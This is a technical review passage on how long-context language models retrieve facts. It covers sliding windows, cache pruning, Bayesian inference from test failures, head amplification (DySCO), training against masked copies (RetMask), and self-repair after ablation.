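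Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage to training signals that weaken quickly with distance in reasoning text, but their measurements only partly fit this explanation. Tokens in the maths solutions stayed related over longer distances (a decay length of about 172 tokens) than tokens in general prose (about 115), and the training signal also weakened with distance during pretraining. The improvement from restoring the matrices is better supported than the explanation.

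### Sliding windows and smaller caches

Another way to save memory is to let each token attend only to the most recent tokens. With such a sliding window of $W$ tokens, position $i$ can attend to positions $i-W+1$ to $i$. RecurrentGemma's window is 2,048 tokens, so a question at the end of a 4,096-token input can attend directly to the second half of the input. In a 32K-token input, it can attend directly to about the last 6%.

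Facts from before the window can still reach the question in steps. A token can take in a fact from within its own window, and a later token can get the fact from that token in the next attention layer. RecurrentGemma 2B has eight attention layers, so a fact could in principle travel about 16,000 tokens through attention alone. But most of these steps happen before the model has read the question, when nothing indicates that this fact will be needed. The recurrent layers can also carry facts forward, but with the same difficulty.

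Michalak and Abreu found signs of both routes in this model. It scored 50.3% on their needle test, which gives partial credit. When they hid the needle from attention while the model wrote its answer, the score fell to 3.7%. Hiding the needle only while the model read the prompt didn't lower the overall score, but it changed the lengths and depths at which the model succeeded. They suggest that retrieval from beyond the window relies on information the model carried forward while reading.

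Developers can also shrink the cache of a full-attention transformer after training. One option is to discard old tokens for every head, but the retrieval heads then cannot retrieve any evidence those tokens contained. DuoAttention instead keeps all past tokens for the retrieval heads only. If a tenth of the heads keep all 100,000 tokens of an input and the rest keep 2,000 each, the cache shrinks to about 12% of its full size. This approach depends on identifying the retrieval heads correctly. If developers select them with a copying test, the heads needed for non-literal questions may lose access to the evidence.

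Bick and colleagues calculate that the ten-head version of Llama 3.2 1B needs 11 MB of memory for 4,096 tokens, compared with 134 MB for the original. The 11 MB figure also assumes a smaller recurrent state, of size 8. They tested this state size only with 20 heads, where the model kept 90% of the original's average score on retrieval-heavy tasks, below the 95% they treat as sufficient.

### Failures by length, amount and distance

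These designs make retrieval harder in different ways. Some of the entries below are inferred from how each design works, and not all of those have been tested directly.

| Design | More text in the input | More to copy | Greater distance to the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state only | More items interfere | Exact copying fails beyond the state's capacity | Old items fade if the state decays |
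| Sliding window only | No direct effect within the window | Little effect within the window | Sharp drop at the window's edge |
| Hybrid with full-attention layers | Small decline in Jamba up to 256K | Little effect if the attention heads work | Little effect if training included long distances |
| Hybrid with attention disabled | Zero at all lengths tested | Zero even for one sentence | Zero at all depths tested |
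| Cache cut for every head | More tokens to discard | Gaps where tokens are missing | Depends on which tokens remain |

Several failures of full-attention models resemble those of recurrent models. On RULER, Yi-34B returned incomplete identifiers, as a model with an overfull state might, although its cache held every digit. It also tended to return values from near the right needle, much as the blurred aggregate heads of recurrent models pick up neighbouring tokens. YaRN-Mistral retrieved single pass keys but failed completely on long lists of pairs, as one would expect if the pairs had to share a small state.

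Dream-7B's errors on distant evidence also looked as though earlier items had faded from memory. But the model could attend to every token, and it recovered most of its accuracy when the input was split into chunks.

Asking the question first also helped GPT-3.5-Turbo, a transformer, in Liu and colleagues' key-value tests, so even this benefit is not unique to recurrent models.

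## What a retrieval failure reveals about a model's components

A transformer with full attention doesn't necessarily lack retrieval heads just because it makes the same errors as a model built without full attention. Even if disabling retrieval heads destroys retrieval, a model that has them could fail at retrieval for other reasons.

Some models have failed retrieval tests badly despite having the components they needed to pass. On long lists of key-value pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo retrieved the values it had missed when the question appeared before the list as well as after it. Llama 3.1 70B retrieved most of the values it had missed on such lists when An and colleagues changed only the encoded distances between tokens.

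### How much a failure raises the probability

A failure is evidence of missing heads only to the extent that models without the heads fail the test more often than models with them. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the heads are absent. Let $f_a$ be the probability of failure if they are absent and $f_p$ the probability of failure if they are present. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{absent} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p\,f_a}{p\,f_a + (1-p)\,f_p}$$

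Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 10,000 models lack retrieval heads. At 64K tokens, a model fails with probability 0.95 without the heads and 0.6 with them. On a literal needle at 1K tokens, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.02.

| Test | Failures among 200 models without the heads | Failures among 9,800 models with the heads | Probability that a failing model lacks the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
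| 64K tokens | 190 | 5,880 | 3% |
| Literal needle, 1K tokens | 180 | 196 | 48% |

A retrieval failure at 64K tokens hardly changes the probability that a model has retrieval heads, because most models with these heads also fail at that length. A failure at 1K tokens lowers it much more, since almost no model with working heads should miss a fact that close to the question. Even then, the model is about as likely to have the heads as not.

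In long-context tests, models commonly succeed at 1K tokens and fail at 64K. If the two results are independent given whether a model has retrieval heads, 19 models without the heads and about 5,760 with them would show this pattern. The probability that a model with this pattern lacks the heads would then be 0.3%, lower than before either test.

On the same assumption, a second failure at 1K would raise the probability of absence from 48% to 98%. But repeated failures often have a common cause. If the prompt's wording caused the first failure, it will probably cause another, so a second test should use different wording and a different answer format.

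The result also depends on the starting probability. Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in all 11 transformers they examined, which supports a low starting probability for ordinary transformers. If the model might be recurrent, 20% could be more reasonable, and the two failures would then give probabilities of 28% and 92%.

### Five explanations and their patterns

If the heads are present, at least four other faults can produce the same wrong answer:

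- The heads may work only over shorter distances. Llama 2 7B, for example, already has the heads that its 80K version uses for retrieval.
- Competing statements may take the heads' attention.
- The heads may read the evidence correctly, but later layers may ignore the result.
- The model may misread the request, as LongChat did when it wrote code for a lookup instead of giving the value.

Each fault should produce a distinct pattern of failures when a tester changes one property of the input at a time. The patterns below are inferred from how each fault would work, and experiments have checked only some of them.

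| Explanation | Length | Depth | Filler | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head can do it | Fails even at 1K | Fails at every depth | Fails even in neutral text | Fails even if the question repeats the evidence's words |
| Heads don't work at such distances | Succeeds up to some length, then fails | Succeeds again when the evidence is close to the question | Fails even in neutral text | Matching words help, but not enough at the longest distances |
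| Competing statements take the attention | Falls as the number of competitors grows | Depends partly on where the competitors are | Succeeds in neutral text of the same length | Succeeds if the question names a detail only the evidence has |
| Later layers ignore what the heads read | Can fail at any length | No particular pattern | May fail in neutral text | Can quote the evidence but can't answer from it |
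| Model misreads the request | Often fails at 1K too | Fails at every depth | Fails in the same way in any filler | Succeeds after rewording or a change of format |

Models that lack retrieval heads and models that misread the request both tend to fail at every length and depth, so the best way to tell them apart is to reword the question. To tell whether a failure comes from distance or from competing text, the tester needs to replace the competing text with neutral filler of the same length.

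Faults can also combine. Suppose the evidence's pre-softmax attention score falls from 10 at a short distance to 9 at a long one, while a nearby competitor scores 9 in both cases. The competitor gets 37% as much attention as the evidence at the short distance and just as much at the long one. A model could then pass a long test with neutral filler and a short test with competitors, yet fail a long test with competitors.

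Measurements inside open models support the competition explanation. Gao and colleagues used 50 samples to find the heads that attended most to the evidence, then measured those heads on 150 others. When hard passages made up 1% of the filler, they received about 3,000 times as much attention as an equal amount of weak filler. At 10%, the ratio was about 340, so the hard passages received 97% of all attention to filler. The heads were clearly present, but a few passages could take most of their attention.

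Internal measurements are harder to interpret for the explanation based on distance. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) measures attention scores before the softmax to find weaknesses in how models handle position. As the paper acknowledges, linking such a weakness to a wrong answer also requires evidence that it affects later computation in the model. A head may score distant tokens poorly without changing the answer, for example because other heads find the same fact.

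### Evidence found but not used

To show that later layers failed to use a fact, researchers first have to show that the model had found it. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) trained a small classifier on each layer's hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream) to identify where in the context the needed information was. The classifiers could often do this even when the model answered incorrectly, a pattern the researchers call "know but don't tell". But a classifier can use information that the model never uses, and a model can encode where a fact is without having copied its content to the position where the answer begins.

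Attention gives more direct evidence, though it has similar limits. *MMLongCite* (2025) tested models that read images and text, and compared how much of the evidence received high attention with how well each model cited its sources. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was usually right when both were high, but its score fell to 38.9 when it attended to the evidence but cited it poorly. A 3-billion-parameter version often answered wrongly even with high attention and good citations, which suggests it didn't understand the evidence.

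A model can also lose a correct value after writing it down. In an example from *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools over long sessions, a model correctly found that a machine had a vibration reading of 1.61. Later, when handling the same data, it recorded the reading as 2.46. The first result shows that the model could retrieve the value. The error may have happened in later layers, or the model may have had to look the number up again and failed.

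Du and colleagues counted retrieval as successful only if the model recited the evidence exactly, so a paraphrase or a missing comma counted as a failure. They caution that a model can fail this test and still be able to extract the information it needs.

### Amplifying what retrieval heads select

A stronger way to tell weak heads from missing ones is to amplify their signal and see whether the right answers return. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *DYSCO* with QRHeads, which are selected by how much attention they give the relevant passage. In their main diagnostic task, Path Traversal, the model receives a list of connections between nodes and must find the path from one node to another. Each node on the correct path has only one outgoing connection, so the model only has to look up one connection after another.

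In Qwen3-8B, single-step accuracy fell from over 90% on short inputs to about 20% at 32K tokens. The QRHeads still ranked the right connection among the top 5% at most steps, but the share of their attention that it received fell sharply. The heads were therefore still responding to the right text, although the top 5% is a loose standard, since it would include 50 connections in a list of 1,000.

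DySCO uses these heads while the model generates its answer. For each new token, it does the following:

1. It runs the lower and middle layers and averages the QRHeads' attention over the input, with some weight on the averages from previous steps.
2. It selects the most attended tokens until they account for at least 95% of this attention, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.
3. It adds $\log \beta$, with $\beta > 1$, to those tokens' scores in every attention head, then runs the whole model to choose the next token.

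Adding $\log \beta$ to a token's attention score multiplies its weight by $\beta$ before the softmax makes the weights sum to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary head puts 2% of its attention on the evidence, 8% on other selected tokens and 90% on the rest of the input. With $\beta = 4$, these shares become 6%, 25% and 69%. The evidence's share grows relative to the unselected text but not relative to the other selected tokens, so DySCO can't directly fix cases where the QRHeads also select a competing statement.

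The table gives accuracy on Path Traversal. DySCO changed no weights.

| Model | 4K (%) | 8K (%) | 16K (%) | 32K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 45 | 19 | 1 |
| with DySCO | 65 | 51 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 67 | 32 | 21 |
| with DySCO | 79 | 71 | 46 | 33 |

At 16K, both models gained 14 points, so they must already have had components that could find and use many of the connections they had missed. At 32K, Qwen3-8B hardly improved, even though its QRHeads still ranked the right connection highly at most steps. A successful rescue is therefore good evidence that a model has such heads, but a failed one is weak evidence that it lacks them.

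With reasoning on and 128K-token inputs, DySCO also raised Qwen3-8B's score by 3.5 points on MRCR and by 6.7 on LongBench v2, which tests reasoning over realistic documents. Ye and colleagues compared DySCO with a version that used random heads, to check whether the choice of heads mattered, and with one that selected tokens only once, at the start.

| How Qwen3-8B's tokens were selected | Path Traversal, 16K | LongBench v2, 64K | ∞BENCH multiple choice, 128K |
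|---|---|---|---|
| No amplification | 19 | 43.4 | 61 |
| 16 random heads, at each step | 20 | 47.0 | 63 |
| 16 QRHeads, once | 23 | 47.5 | 64 |
| 16 QRHeads, at each step | 33 | 51.2 | 66 |

Random heads produced only 1 of the 14 points gained on Path Traversal but nearly half the gain on LongBench v2, so Path Traversal is the better evidence that QRHeads had the missing information. Selecting tokens only once also helped much less on Path Traversal, as expected in a task where each step needs a different connection.

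### Training against a masked copy

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, strengthened retrieval heads through training instead. Their method, RetMask, first finds the heads with Wu and colleagues' copying test and makes a copy of the model with those heads masked. Both versions answer the same ordinary user requests. RetMask then trains the original model to prefer its own answers to the masked copy's, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one.

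Forty heads were masked in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows scores at 128K tokens on HELMET, a benchmark with seven kinds of long-context task, and includes separate scores for three of them. The other rows are controls in which the rejected answers came from a different source.

| Source of the rejected answers | Average of all seven | Exact recall | Answers with citations | Ranking passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
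| No training | 46.40 | 95.13 | 3.09 | 13.73 |
| Smaller model | 47.53 | 94.19 | 4.22 | 13.44 |
| Random heads masked | 47.04 | 96.38 | 3.88 | 10.79 |
| Non-retrieval heads masked | 47.19 | 96.69 | 3.45 | 11.38 |
| Retrieval heads masked (RetMask) | 48.68 | 95.44 | 5.25 | 18.16 |

RetMask raised the average by 2.28 points, but training against a smaller model's answers raised it by 1.13, so only about half of the gain depends on masking retrieval heads. The clearest advantage over the controls was in ranking passages. Exact recall barely changed, although the copying test used to choose the heads measures this kind of task. Masking other heads improved exact recall slightly more, but Llama had little room to improve there.

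Other results suggest that the training strengthened existing heads. The requests averaged only 64 tokens, so they gave the model no practice at finding distant facts. The masked heads' retrieval scores rose by an average of 0.051, while the remaining heads' scores rose by 0.001.

Qwen3-8B improved less, from 44.73 to 45.62 at 128K, and the random-mask control did slightly better, with 45.86. At shorter lengths, the control lowered Qwen's scores and RetMask did better. Ma and Okazaki attribute the small gains to Qwen spreading retrieval over more heads. When they mask the top heads, others compensate, so the masked copy's answers are not bad enough to be of much use in training the original model. This explanation fits their results, but they tested only four models.

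RetMask is a weaker diagnostic than DySCO because it changes the weights, so an improvement alone doesn't show whether the model already had the ability or gained it in training. In this case, though, the researchers had detected the heads before training, and Llama had already scored 95% on exact recall, which showed that it could copy from long inputs. A harder test would use a model that fails to retrieve literal needles.

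### Compensation after ablation

Disabling retrieval heads may not destroy retrieval if only a few are disabled. Wu and colleagues masked 20 or more heads at a time. When researchers remove less of a model, the remaining parts can partly make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much later layers compensate when an attention layer is disrupted. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they replaced one attention layer's output at a time with output from other prompts. For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers reversed about 70% of the drop in the logit of the model's top answer.

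Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads, though it varied greatly from token to token. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. Some of this happens because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream's vector shorter, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. By a rough estimate, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution.

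Some models also have backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied the small version of GPT-2 on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three heads normally copy the name, but removing them only reduces the lead of "Mary" over "John" from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each group alone.

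While the three main heads work, a fully dormant backup head looks the same as a head that does nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much damage removing each head does, both before and after removing the main ones. Their ranking places a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. A search for retrieval heads in an intact model could miss backups in the same way.

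A model can compensate for a lost component without having a backup. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. *Copy Suppression* (2023) removes the three name-copying heads and attributes 39% of the resulting self-repair to two heads that suppress names in this way. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition already exists in the intact model, so the apparent repair is not a special response to damage.

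Larger models may compensate less for the loss of retrieval heads. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed these heads from six Pythia models and tested them on the same kind of sentence. They compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits to the correct name's lead. The 410-million-parameter model made up for the whole loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model's lead still fell by about 0.38 logits. So an ablation that looks harmless in a small model may understate what the same kind of head does in a large one.

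Most of these experiments used short prompts, so they don't show how well models compensate in long ones. In Lin and colleagues' needle tests, other heads began to copy after some were masked, but accuracy still fell to zero. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads. If that is right, models may have less backup for literal copying than for choosing a name.

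### Success without retrieval heads

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model has retrieval heads. The fact may already be stored in the model's weights, or a recurrent state may have carried it. In a commercial product, other software may have found the passage before the model processed it. Ye and colleagues list several kinds of system that do this, including search that passes selected text to the model, tools that compress the prompt, separate memories, and repeated calls to a model on parts of the input.

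With such a system, a fact from a million-token upload might reach the model in a prompt of 2,000 tokens. The model still has to copy the fact from that prompt, so a correct answer may show that the model can retrieve over short distances, but it isn't evidence about longer ones.

Some questions make outside help, such as summarising or search, less likely to succeed, though no single question rules out every kind. A summary written before the question arrives would probably leave out most of 1,000 random identifiers, so a correct answer about any one of them is evidence that the system didn't rely on a summary. Search could find the identifier easily, but it would have more trouble finding the third of eight identical requests, as in MRCR.

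### Closed models

Outside researchers can't mask a closed model's heads or measure their attention, so they can't show directly that retrieval heads are missing. They can sometimes show that a failure has another cause. If the model answers correctly after they reword the question or replace competing statements with neutral text of the same length, it had some means of retrieving the fact. If it answers correctly only after they shorten the input, it can retrieve the fact over a short distance, and both distance and competition remain possible causes of the failure.

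A test that changes several properties at once can't show which one caused a failure. Ghaffari and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find a value among similar records. It answered all ten questions correctly with 100 records (about 9,000 tokens) and eight out of ten with 300, 500 and 1,000 records each (up to about 85,000 tokens). The number of competing records and the number of tokens increased together, so either could have caused the errors. With only ten questions at each size, two errors might also be due to chance.

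Testers can also give the evidence directly to a system that has failed. If it still answers wrongly, it probably can't use the evidence, whatever its retrieval is like. *MemTrace* (2026) used this approach for long-term memory. Of 300 questions, 59 were solved. For the other 241, a simple search tool reached the evidence for 220 and missed it for 21. *MemTrace* then supplied the evidence for questions like these 220 to see which ones the systems could answer. It concludes that most errors did not come from unreachable evidence. But the search tool was separate from the systems' own retrieval, so its success shows that the evidence was easy to find, not that the systems had found it.

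For a closed product, even a failure on a literal needle at 1K tokens is weaker evidence of missing retrieval heads than in the invented example. The product may refuse the request, or its software may pass the wrong text to the model. If such problems cause failures in 5% of cases whether or not the heads are present, a failure implies about a 21% probability that the heads are missing, instead of 48%.
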